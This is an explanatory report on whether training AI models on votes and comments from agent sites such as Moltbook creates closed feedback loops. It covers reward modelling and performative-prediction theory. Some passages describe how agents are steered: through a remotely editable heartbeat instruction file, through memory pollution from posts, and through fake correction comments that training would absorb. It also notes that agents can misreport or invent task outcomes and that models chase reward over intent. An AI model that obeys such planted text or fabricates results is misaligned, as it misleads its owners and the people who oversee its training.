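# Training AI on reward signals from sites populated by AI agents, and the risk of closed feedback loops

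## The question and the parts of the loop

An agent site is an online community where AI agents produce most of the posts, comments and votes. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude, chooses actions and carries them out without a person approving each one. The best-known agent site is Moltbook, a discussion forum that opened in January 2026. Agents there produce a large amount of text, some of it with votes attached, and AI developers routinely train models on scored text. A developer could therefore train a new model on what agents post and upvote. Copies of that model would then post and vote on the same site, and a later round of training could use those posts and votes.

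Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, raised this question in February 2026, a few days after Moltbook opened, in *Into the mist*, an essay in issue 443 of the newsletter Import AI. He asked what happens when someone filters the site for posts that yield either "rich discussion" or "provable real world problem solving" and turns the whole site into "a long-horizon RL environment for training future systems". (RL stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs.) He then asked what happens when the resulting models return to Moltbook. Clark did not try to answer the question, which appears in a list of speculative ones, including others about agents trading in cryptocurrency and posting paid jobs for humans. The first filter is more subjective than the second, because the richness of a discussion depends on who is reading it, unlike whether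 a program runs.

### How Moltbook works

Most agents on Moltbook run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. OpenClaw runs in the background on the owner's computer, where it can open files and use messaging apps, and it relies on a separate language model to make each decision. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) gives Claude, GPT and Gemini as examples. The owner shapes the agent with a few plain-text files about its character, working rules and user. In *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe these agents as personal assistants, coding agents and creative tools that take part in forums when they are not busy with their main tasks.

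Matt Schlicht launched the site on 28 January 2026 and has said that his OpenClaw agent built all of it, according to *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026). The design follows Reddit. Agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment on one another's posts, and vote. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) summarises the rules, under which each upvote adds one point to the author's karma and each downvote subtracts one. Scores also affect how posts rank in the feed. Humans are allowed to read but not post, though the site has had trouble enforcing this, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people may have written some of the posts.

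Two days after Moltbook's launch, *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) described how an agent joins the site. The owner starts the process by sending the agent a link to a file called skill.md. The agent follows the steps in the file, registers an account and returns a link, and the owner confirms ownership with a post on X. In the most important step, the agent adds an entry to its list of periodic tasks, which OpenClaw calls the heartbeat. The entry is an instruction to fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook's server and follow it if more than four hours have passed since the last visit. Whoever controls that server can then change what tens of thousands of agents do by editing that file.

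The operators have edited the instruction files often. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the site's first 40 days and compared them with 41 archived copies of the files. On 5 February the operators cut the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. On 8 February they capped what an agent could do in its first 24 hours, and the average number of first-day actions fell by 88%. Around 1 March they rewrote the heartbeat file to include a line against posting merely because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. These are before-and-after comparisons on a site whose population was changing fast, so other causes may have contributed to the 48% fall. The cap almost certainly explains the 88% fall, which happened overnight, right after the cap was introduced.

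Figures for the site's size vary widely, mostly because registering an account is easy. The homepage that Willison saw on 30 January listed 32,912 agents. Within 72 hours of launch Moltbook was claiming 1.5 million, and by June about 2.9 million agents were registered, of which about 207,000 had a verified human owner. The most important figure is the number of active agents, which was roughly 185,000 when *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, last revised in October) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from them.

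Meta announced on 10 March 2026 that it was buying Moltbook for an undisclosed price and hiring Schlicht and a co-founder, Ben Parr, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The pair joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, which builds the company's AI models. Late in 2026 Moltbook is still running under Meta's ownership, but many of its imitators are not. Chen and colleagues cite a community count of more than 130 agent platforms, at least 40% of which stopped working soon after they appeared.

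The purchase makes Clark's question more practical than it was in February, because one company now holds the posts, the votes and the instruction file, and also trains large models. In a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, Meta spoke of agents working for people and businesses and of an "always-on directory" that connects them, but did not mention training data. The purchase alone is not evidence of a plan to train on Moltbook data.

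### What training does to a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train the model by changing its weights in stages.

Pretraining comes first and takes the most computing power. The model predicts each next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, using the words before it. After each prediction, the training process adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text in the appropriate style. Pretraining does not weigh posts by quality, so unless someone filters the text beforehand, a forum comment that everybody ignored counts as much as a famous one.

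Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples the developer has chosen, such as questions with good answers. The model learns to imitate these examples.

Reinforcement learning trains a model without giving it examples to copy. The model produces an answer or a series of actions and receives a number, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. After many repetitions, the model produces whatever raises the reward, which may not be what the developer intended. When there are too many outputs for people to judge by hand, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two outputs a judge would prefer, and use its score as the reward.

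An environment is the setting in which the model acts and earns its reward. In a long-horizon environment, the model takes many actions before it receives the reward. A programming task with automatic tests is a simple environment. A forum of AI agents would be an unusual one, because nearly everything that reacts to the model is another model.

### One post, once around

One of the posts that Willison picked out in January came from m/todayilearned, a submolt for small discoveries. An agent reported that its owner had connected an Android phone so that the agent could operate it remotely. It had opened Google Maps as a test, then scrolled through TikTok. The post began with a joke about having been given hands and ended with a link to a setup guide, which Willison found really useful. The post is real, but the rest of this example is hypothetical and describes what would happen if a developer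 used the post as Clark imagined.

Other agents come across the post on their next scheduled visits, and some upvote it or comment. These reactions add up to an engagement signal, a score built from votes, comments or karma. Alternatively, someone follows the guide on a fresh phone and sees whether Maps opens. That is an external check, since the outcome does not depend on any model's opinion. Another agent could also read the guide and declare it correct, but if the judge is the same model as the writer, or a closely related one, this amounts to self-verification, and the judge may well share the writer's mistake.

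The developer turns one of these results into a number and uses it as reward. Say the phone post collected 200 upvotes and a duller post from the same day collected three. A reward model that learns from many such pairs will score new text by its resemblance to the winners, and the model being trained will learn to write text that scores well. What that model learns depends on why the voters liked the post, which the count of 200 doesn't show. If they valued the clear instructions, the model learns to write clearer instructions. If they voted for the joke about hands, it gets better at opening jokes, and it may learn to tell the story without having operated any phone.

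Then the new model arrives on the site. This only requires changing a setting, because an OpenClaw agent can switch models and keep its name, karma and files. (One of the prominent posts Clark came across in February was about how it feels to be moved from Claude 4.5 Opus to Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.) The agents that have switched now write posts in the new manner, and they also vote. If training has made the model favor a certain kind of post when reading as well as writing, which is plausible but needs evidence, the next batch of scores will partly reflect the previous one. A developer who trains again on those scores has completed one cycle of the loop.

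No known study has run this whole sequence on an agent site. Researchers have studied its parts separately, through theory, training experiments and measurements of what agents do on Moltbook.

### Three routes from a site to a model

Reward is only one way posts on an agent site can change how models behave, and the other ways are already possible.

The oldest route is pretraining text. Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School, observed in Fortune (2026) that models have been trained on many Reddit posts and science fiction stories about AI, so an agent told to post on Moltbook will produce something like a Reddit comment with AI clichés in it. Moltbook posts can become training text in the same way, since they are public and Zerhoudi and colleagues have put their collection online for anyone to download. This route is slow because a post can't affect a model until the next big training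 run, but it doesn't require votes.

Posts can affect agents fastest through context, the text a language model is working from at the moment, because this requires no change to the model's weights. A post becomes part of an agent's context when the agent reads it, and its influence can outlast the visit. OpenClaw agents begin each session by reading their logs for that day and the day before, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?*, and owners can add a longer-term memory file. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) treats this as a security problem and points out that posts reach an agent together with signals of authority and endorsement. Votes can therefore influence agents even without training.

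Chen and colleagues give an example of what spreads this way. One agent published a warning about a security hole in a shared skill file (a set of instructions that agents can install). Within 24 hours another agent had built and shared a tool to check for it, and others then improved on the approach. The example comes from the daily notes of a single observer on a team that runs agents on these sites, so it is evidence that such exchanges happen but little evidence of how often. It is also unclear how much the typical agent retains. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook's agents as having no persistent memory between sessions, which is hard to reconcile with the log files. Retention probably varies with the owner's settings, which are stored on private machines where outsiders cannot count them.

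Clark's question about training concerns reward, the route in which scores change a model's weights. The other two routes make the question harder to answer by watching the site. If posts on Moltbook become more alike in the months after a new model arrives, the cause could be training on votes, pretraining on older Moltbook text, a popular post that thousands of agents read in the same week, or a new line in heartbeat.md. Telling these apart would take an experiment that holds some of them fixed.

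### When a loop is closed

A loop is closed when the texts, their scores and the next audience all come from models shaped by earlier rounds of training, and little information gets in from outside. Few real systems fit this definition completely. Closure is a matter of degree, and a loop can be nearly closed in one of these respects and fully open in another.

Zerhoudi and colleagues extracted 971,325 links from Moltbook posts and comments and found that 48% led to ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw skills, and another 10% to Moltbook itself. Only 0.18% led to Wikipedia or the preprint repository arXiv. These figures suggest a closed loop, but they are a poor guide to what the better posts contain, because four-fifths of the links were in comments, in a pattern the researchers attributed to automated spam. The phone post contained information from outside the site, reporting that a particular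 agent had tried something on a particular phone and that it had worked. As long as agents spend most of their time on jobs for people, some of what they write will be about those jobs.

Where a post's score comes from is a separate question from where its content comes from, and it matters more for training. A post may be full of outside facts and still get its reward from voters who never check any of them. Conversely, if one model writes every attempted proof of a theorem and a proof checker decides which ones count, the texts come from a closed source but the reward does not. A rough test is whether the score would change if all the voters were replaced with different models. A vote count might change a great deal, while the proof checker's verdict would stay the same.

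The audience on the live site is mixed because owners choose among models from competing companies, and no single developer's training reaches all of those models at once. Training on the live site would be slow, since agents visit only every half hour or so and reinforcement learning needs a very large number of scored attempts quickly. A developer who took up Clark's idea would probably build a private copy of the site and fill it with its own models, which can read and vote around the clock. That copy would be the most practical version of the environment but also the most closed, because it would have no owners, no phones and no models from other companies.

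## How votes and solved problems become a reward

A developer who builds a private copy of an agent site still has to decide how to score each post or thread. Most scoring methods are older than Moltbook, because AI companies have trained language models on votes from human forums since at least 2019.

### Votes from human forums

OpenAI used Reddit votes as a simple filter when it built GPT-2 in 2019. To get pretraining text of better quality than the average web page, it collected pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, and named the collection WebText. The votes only decided which pages were included, so a page from a post with three karma counted as much as one from a post with 3,000.

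Two years later, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used votes to compare texts. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), they paired answers with different scores from forums including Reddit and Stack Exchange, and trained a model to pick the one with the higher score. They called this preference model pretraining because it came before training on a smaller set of more expensive human judgments. It reduced the number of those judgments the model needed.

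Anthropic did not release its Reddit data, but Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) released a similar collection, the *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset*. It holds about 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits, on subjects from baking to legal advice, and both comments in a pair answer the same post. More people see early comments, which therefore collect more votes whatever their quality. To correct for this, the researchers kept a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was also the newer one. A model trained on these pairs picked the higher-scoring comment 72–73% of the time in tests.

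Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the winning comment is not necessarily the more factual one. Reddit also displays scores, and a high score attracts more votes, so the votes are not independent. An agent site would have both problems, and its voters would also lack physical experience of the things they judge. For example, Ethayarajh and colleagues include a sample question about how to take raspberries apart. Reddit users who vote on the answers have handled raspberries, which AI agents have not.

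### From comparisons to a score

A comparison shows which of two texts won, while reinforcement learning needs a number for one text at a time. Developers usually get from one to the other with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each text a hidden score, r, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

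P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

With equal scores, each text wins half the time. A lead of one point gives A a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out the usual method, in which the developer fits a reward model by maximum likelihood. The reward model takes a text and outputs its score, r, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded wins as probable as possible. The adjustments are largest when the winning text had a much lower score than the losing one. Once trained, the reward model can score text that nobody has voted on, including text that the AI being trained has just written.

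The formula takes the winner of each pair as given, so what the reward model learns depends on how the developer picks the winner. Suppose post A has 20 upvotes from 1,000 views (2%), while post B has five upvotes from 100 views (5%). If the developer compares raw counts, A wins and the reward model learns to prefer text like A. If the developer compares upvotes per view, B wins and the model learns to prefer text like B. Raw counts partly measure how prominently the site displayed each post.

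Rates per view are noisier when a post has few views. If three of B's five voters had scrolled past, its rate would have been 2%, the same as A's. The method also requires view counts. The site's operator can collect these by logging what its server sends to each agent, but an outsider with a download of posts and scores may not have them. The timestamp rule from the Stanford dataset needs only public information, but if A were the older post, it would discard this pair instead of counting B as the winner.

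Such labels also omit the margin of victory, so 20 votes against 5 gives the same label as 20 against 19. *VPO* (2024) uses the Reddit scores of both comments to set how strongly the model should prefer the winner.

Citations have the same exposure problem as votes, since older papers have had longer to collect them and some fields cite more than others. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by pairing papers from the same field and period, one of which had significantly more citations. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers and trained a judge model to predict the more cited paper in each pair from titles and abstracts. Their judge with 30 billion weights was right on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. It did about as well on papers from 2025, which were newer than any in its training data.

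In the second stage, this judge supplied the reward for a model that proposes research ideas. The model wrote a group of ideas for each prompt, the judge compared every idea with every other, and each idea's reward was its share of wins. A developer could copy this method on an agent site by pairing posts from the same submolt and the same hour, but the copy would have the same weakness. Human researchers' citations shaped the judge, but no new citations came in during the second stage, when one model wrote ideas and another scored them. The judge's accuracy on real papers is well supported, but the impact of the new ideas is only a prediction.

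### Training on the preferred output

Meta has already built a system that turns human users' reactions into a reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that estimates the chance that a user will give a message from the Meta AI chatbot a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, so Meta trained the model on a million messages selected so that 10% had one, to give it enough examples. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average estimate had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. This setting avoids the problem with views, because a chatbot's message normally has one reader.

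The team used this estimate as a reward alongside two others, for helpfulness and safety. They trained the model with a form of rejection fine-tuning, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model trains on that answer as it would on an example written by a person. Here the model wrote four answers per prompt. The best of four falls, on average, at about the 80th percentile of the model's own answers as ranked by the reward model, so each round moves the model toward the upper end of its existing range.

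Han and colleagues then tested the resulting models on live users, with at least a million prompts for each version. Hearts rose by 9.7% when the heart reward had a small weight and by 28% when it had a larger one. The larger weight reduced helpfulness more, and too much weight led to sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The experiment shows that, ten months before it bought Moltbook, Meta could train a model on users' reactions and measure the effect on similar users.

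Rejection fine-tuning could be even simpler on an agent site, where thousands of posts already have scores. A developer could fine-tune on the top tenth by votes per view, without a reward model. This is probably the easiest way to apply Clark's filter for "rich discussion". The model would then imitate the best-received posts of many different models, whereas Meta's chatbot imitated its own best answers. Unlike in reinforcement learning, it would learn nothing directly from the rejected posts, because the developer leaves them out of the training set.

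### A thread as one long task

Clark also imagined the whole site as a long-horizon environment. According to Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, training on human preferences often treats each response as a separate case, while training for agents aims at the total reward over a whole sequence of actions. The usual way to credit an action at time t is to add up everything that follows, with later rewards counting for less:

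G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

Here γ is a number slightly below 1. Suppose an agent opens a thread with a question about a broken script, answers requests for details, tries two suggestions and finally posts a fix, taking 12 actions. The developer gives a reward of 1 at the end if the script runs, and no reward before then. With γ at 0.95, the final action gets full credit and the opening question gets 0.95 to the power of 11, or 0.57. The opening question may have contained the one detail that made the fix possible, but the formula can't show that from a single thread. Training has to average over many threads to identify which actions helped.

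The same arithmetic works if the final reward is the thread's vote total a day later. But votes also depend on things the agent doesn't control, such as what else was in the feed that day, so the developer would need many more threads to separate good actions from lucky ones.

A private copy of the site would make this much easier, because it would allow a fair comparison of alternatives. On Moltbook, an agent can't post four versions of the same reply to the same comment and see how each one does. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes something close to this in simulated team discussions, where one model plays every member of the team. At each turn, the model writes several candidate messages from the same briefing and conversation. The system scores all of them for use in training and picks one at random to continue the discussion.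 It then updates the model and starts new discussions, with the updated model playing every team member.

The loop in these team discussions is already partly closed, because one model writes all the texts and makes up the whole audience. But members are rewarded for sharing useful information, asking for what they lack and reaching a good private answer, not for writing messages the other members like. Replacing that reward with votes from the same model would close the loop completely.

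### Learning from the next reply

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses whatever follows an agent's action, rather than votes, to train it. The system treats a user's reply, a program's error message or a passed test as information about what the agent just did. Scoring and training run separately from the model that serves the user, so the agent can keep working during both.

A judge model reads each action together with what came next and looks for two kinds of signal. The evaluative signal is a verdict on the action. If the user asks the same thing again, for example, that counts as dissatisfaction. The judge votes +1, 0 or −1 several times, and the majority becomes the reward. The directive signal is a correction, such as a user's complaint that the agent should have checked a file first. The judge condenses the complaint into a hint and adds it to the original prompt.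 The system then calculates how likely the same model would have been to choose each word of its answer with the hint present, and training moves the model toward those choices even without the hint. Corrections are rarer than verdicts, but each one provides guidance on every word instead of a single number per turn.

In the main tests, another language model, Qwen3-32B, played a student who wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions needed before the agent's opening response suited the user three times in a row. When one model served all three users, the combined method took 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 for verdicts alone and 29.7 for corrections alone. When each user had a separate model, the combined method took 15.0, about the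 same as a memory tool that did not change the weights (15.1). The preferences were easy to detect because the researchers defined them by features such as bold text, length and warm phrases.

For longer tasks, the researchers also added the judge's average verdict on each step to the reward for the final outcome. This raised the score from 0.19 to 0.25 for agents that call software tools and from 0.31 to 0.33 for agents that operate a screen. The screen result is weak evidence of a general gain, because the team tested that agent on its training tasks.

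None of these tests involved an agent site, but the method needs little change to run on one, because a comment on a post is also a response to an action. The comment would be weaker evidence, though. A person who asked for a working script complains when it fails, and the complaint contains information about the script. An agent that comments on a posted script usually has no use for it and may not have run it. If the agent writes a polite compliment, a judge that looks for satisfied replies will probably return +1. In the personal-agent tests, the judge was the same small model as the one being trained, so any outside information had to come from the replies.

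Corrections are the larger risk. Anyone with an agent on the site could write a comment that looks like a correction, and the system would turn it into a hint and train on it. A false comment can already mislead an agent that reads it, but training on it would change the model for every later user, including people who don't use Moltbook.

The tests do not cover this case, although a language model wrote the replies there too. The researchers gave each simulated user a fixed preference, and training never changed the model that played the users. On a closed agent site, the commenters would also receive the new weights, so their preferences could shift from round to round.

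Training of this kind would let votes and comments shape what agents post, which they do not seem to do at present. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) compared agents' later posts on Moltbook with their own earlier posts that had done well or poorly. If agents learned from feedback, their next posts should have moved toward the ones that did well. On average, the new posts were no closer to those than to the ones that did poorly, and the results largely overlapped with those from shuffled data. Most agents kept writing as their model and instructions led them to.

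### What could count as provable

Clark's other filter, for "provable real world problem solving", sounds safer than a vote count, but "provable" could refer to several kinds of evidence.

A passed test is the most common kind of reward signal in current training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the software company JetBrains, describes a reinforcement learning stage that uses only prompts whose answers a program can check for correctness. The developers chose these prompts to avoid using a reward model, whose errors could outweigh the useful signal. Agent sites rarely supply such checks, so a developer would have to find posts that state a problem precisely enough, write a test for each, and run the proposed solution. If the same agent wrote both the solution and the test, the test may not catch what the agent overlooked.

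A proof checker is stricter because it verifies every step of a formal argument. But it can't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, so a person or another model still has to do that. It also works only on problems that can be stated formally, which excludes most of what owners ask personal agents to do.

Many of those jobs, like the phone guide, could have a confirmed outcome instead. For a refund, it would be whether the money reached the customer's account. Agents also produce many smaller outcomes, and Wang and colleagues train on several of them, including exit codes (the numbers with which programs report success or failure) and changes on the screen. But the records of these outcomes are on the owner's machine. The site receives only the agent's report of them, and an agent can misread a result or make one up. The developer would have to repeat the work or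 obtain the logs to turn that report into an external check.

The easiest evidence to get that a fix worked is other agents saying so. A thread with 30 such comments looks well confirmed, and a filter for solved problems could easily accept it. If some of those agents installed the fix and ran it, their comments report separate outcomes and are strong evidence. If they only read the post and found it convincing, the thread is a case of self-verification and has all the weaknesses of that method. The comments often don't show which happened.

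The filter also changes the mix of problems. Posts about code are much easier to test than posts about negotiating with a landlord, so a model trained on the remaining problems would practise mostly on code. Tong and colleagues cite this limit of checkable rewards as a reason to use community feedback for open-ended work. A developer therefore has to trade breadth against reliable scores, and may be tempted to use votes for problems that can't be tested.

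### Whether anyone trains on agent sites

At least one group has trained a model on Moltbook text. For *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and Schneider-Kamp (2026) collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the site's first 12 days and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model. The model's score on a measure of truthfulness fell from 0.366 to 0.187. Because the model was fine-tuned on what agents wrote, the result is a warning about the text but provides little evidence about votes as a reward. The group has published the data and the resulting models, so anyone can repeat or extend the work.

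No known paper uses votes from Moltbook or any other agent site as a reward. The closest published examples take their reward signals from chatbot users, citations or simulated owners.

Less is public about what companies do. Moltbook revised its terms of service within days of its sale to Meta. Digital Today, citing Business Insider, reported that the main change made users responsible for everything their agents do. Meta's privacy policy is more relevant to training. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, the July 2026 version allows Meta to train AI on public content from Facebook, Instagram and "other Meta Products". It is unclear whether Moltbook counts as one of those products. Even if it does, permission to train on posts is not evidence that Meta has done so, let alone that it has used the votes.

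OpenAI also has a connection to these agents. Fortune reported that it hired Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, in February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the time that Steinberger would work on personal agents that interact with one another. This again shows an interest in such agents, but the announcement did not concern training data.

Laws in the EU and California require developers to publish summaries of their training data, which might reveal that a developer used text from an agent site. But an accurate summary could still omit what earned a reward in reinforcement learning. Developers also publish few details of their training environments, so one could run a private copy of an agent site without outsiders finding out. The lack of public examples is therefore only weak evidence that no developer is training on rewards from agent sites.

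## Theory: what repeated retraining converges to

Once a developer deploys a model trained on votes to an agent site, that model's posts and votes become part of the next training data. Since 2020, researchers have studied this kind of feedback under the name performative prediction. A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

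Most of the theory is about predictive models, so it applies most directly to a reward model that predicts votes. The questions are whether repeated retraining converges to a single model, and whether that model is any good.

### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) describes the feedback with a distribution map, which takes a model's weights, θ, and returns Data(θ), the distribution of data that appears after the model is deployed. On an agent site, this would be the mix of posts and votes the site produces with the model in use. In ordinary machine learning, Data(θ) is the same for every θ.

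Retraining, which they call repeated risk minimization, fits each new model to the data that the previous one produced:

θ_(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average loss on Data(θ_t)

The loss measures error, for instance as the squared difference between predicted and actual votes. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on the data the site produces under its influence, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data the site would produce under that other model's influence.

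A coin-flipping example from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference, and it can be adapted to votes. Suppose half of the posts on a site contain a working guide. With no model involved, readers upvote posts with a guide 70% of the time and other posts 30% of the time. Then a model starts predicting the chance of an upvote, and readers partly follow it. For every 10 points a prediction is above or below 50%, the real chance moves 2 points in the same direction. The first model predicts 70% for posts with a guide. Deploying it raises the real figure to 74%, so the next model predicts 74%, which raises the figure to 74.8%. Repeated retraining approaches the stable model, which predicts 75% for these posts and matches the votes it produces.

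The optimal model predicts an upvote rate of 83%, although only 77% of readers then upvote. Its inflated prediction makes the votes more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, so its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. A developer who only retrains would never find the optimal model, because 75% is the best prediction for the data the stable model produces.

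Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey of performative prediction, call the two ways of reducing error learning and steering. Learning means fitting the model to the data as they are, and steering means changing the data so that they are easier to fit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data that result from deploying a stable model never contradict it, even when a better model exists. Stability is therefore weak evidence that a model trained on an agent site is good, since every model would be stable if agents upvoted exactly what it predicted.

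### The condition for convergence

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model under a condition on three quantities:

- The sensitivity, s, limits how far the data can move when the weights change by one unit. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, which multiplies the amount of probability that has to move by how far it has to go.
- The strong convexity, c, is the minimum curvature of the loss. A loss with a large c is like a steep bowl with one clear bottom.
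- The smoothness, m, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the weights change by one unit.

The condition is that the sensitivity must be smaller than the strong convexity divided by the smoothness:

s < c / m

Changing the weights by one unit moves the data by at most s, which changes the slope of the bowl by at most s·m. Because the slope rises by at least c per unit, the bottom of the bowl shifts by at most s·m/c. If this number is below 1, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most that number. At 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its original size. A low sensitivity also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one.

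Retraining can fail if any part of the condition does not hold. Suppose jokes get upvotes only while the model predicts a success rate below one half, perhaps because a higher prediction leads agents to flood the site with jokes. If the model predicts 0, jokes succeed, so the next model predicts 1. Then jokes fail, and the next model predicts 0. Retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever and never reaches the optimal prediction of one half.

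Nobody can currently verify the condition for a language model on an agent site. One problem is that a neural network's loss is not convex, or bowl-shaped, in its weights. It has many low points, and quite different weights can produce the same outputs. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes two ways around this. One restates the condition in terms of the model's outputs, which makes convexity much easier to satisfy. The other drops convexity but guarantees only an approximately stable result.

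The sensitivity is even harder to measure, because that requires deploying many different models and recording how the data change in response to each. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world dataset collected this way. Most experiments take an ordinary dataset and add an artificial reaction, such as loan applicants who adjust their finances to score better with the bank's model. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. That is unlikely on a forum, where old posts, karma and agents' memory files remain after a model is replaced. Extensions of the theory allow for these lasting effects, but they need their own sensitivity condition.

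A private copy of the site would make the measurements practical, since a developer could run hundreds of versions and see how the votes respond. But the results might not carry over to other users. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained on a sample that reacts to predictions and then released to a population that also reacts. In the worst case its bounds allow, the sample makes the predictions come true while the population acts against them. Similarly, agents in a private copy could confirm a model's idea of a good post while users of the live site would reject it.

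Even where someone could check the condition, it covers only weak feedback, as *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) points out. Feedback on a closed agent site would probably be strong, because the retrained models would both write the posts and vote on them.

### The stable signal

Moritz Hardt, one of the four researchers behind the original theory, published a result for strong feedback in July 2026. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) splits the outcome into a part that depends on the deployed model and a part that doesn't. Let f(x) be the deployed model's prediction for post x, in votes above or below the site's average. The average number of votes the post then gets is

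a·f*(x) + b·f(x)

Here f* is the stable signal, which does not change with the model, and a is its strength. The feedback strength, b, is the number of extra votes the post gets for each extra vote the model predicts. On an agent site, b would be positive if the voters had learned from the same scores as the model, and negative if they tired of whatever the model promoted.

The developer now trains a new model on these votes. For each post, training looks for the number y that minimizes (y − v)² + d·y², where v is the average vote count above. The term with d penalizes large predictions. Developers often add such a penalty to stop a model from memorizing noise, but here it serves to control the feedback. At the minimum the slope is zero, so 2(y − v) + 2d·y = 0, and therefore y = v/(1 + d). Substituting the expression for v gives the next model:

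f_(t+1) = (a·f* + b·f_t) / (1 + d)

If retraining settles, the next model equals the current one. Setting both to f and solving gives the limit:

f = a·f* / (1 + d − b)

Subtracting this limit from both sides of the update shows that each round multiplies the remaining gap by b/(1 + d). Retraining converges from any starting point if the size of b is less than 1 + d, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence however strong the feedback is.

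Take a = 0.2, b = 0.9 and no penalty, and consider two posts. One has clear instructions and a stable signal of 10 votes. The other has only a good joke and a stable signal of zero. By accident, the first model predicts 0 for the instructions and 10 for the joke. One round later the predictions are 2 and 9, then 3.8 and 8.1, and by the fourth round the instructions are ahead. The starting model's quirks halve about every 6.6 rounds. The prediction for the instructions approaches 20, twice the stable signal, because the feedback amplifies it. Other values give different results:

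| a | b | d | Gap multiplied each round by | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 2f* |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | none, predictions diverge |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | about 0.67f* |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 for every post |

Whenever a is above zero and the process converges, the limit is a positive multiple of f*. The final predictions can be too high or too low overall, but they rank posts in the same order as the stable signal, even if that signal is weak. Hardt gives the example of a platform where clicks depend 90% on how prominently it displays an item and 10% on the item's quality. With retraining, the predictions there eventually rank items by quality. When a is zero, the predictions end up uninformative. They usually fade to zero or grow without limit, but if b equals exactly 1 + d, they keep the first model's quirks forever.

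If only the order matters, a developer can skip the penalty and rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after every round. Hardt proved that this finds the direction of the stable signal for any positive b, unless the first model is its exact opposite. Each round multiplies the error, measured as an angle, by at most b/(a + b). This can be slow: with a = 0.01 and b = 1, the bound takes about 70 rounds to halve, or nearly six years at one new model a month. In the meantime, the site could change for other reasons.

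### Measuring the feedback

A developer can use the same equation to estimate the feedback from three successive models. For the post with instructions, the predictions were 0, 2 and 3.8, so they rose by 2 and then by 1.8. Without a penalty, b is the second change divided by the first, or 0.9. Subtracting b times the first prediction from the second leaves 2, the stable part of this post's votes. With a penalty, b is the ratio of the changes times 1 + d. Hardt's formula combines the changes for all posts at once. The method works even if retraining does not converge.

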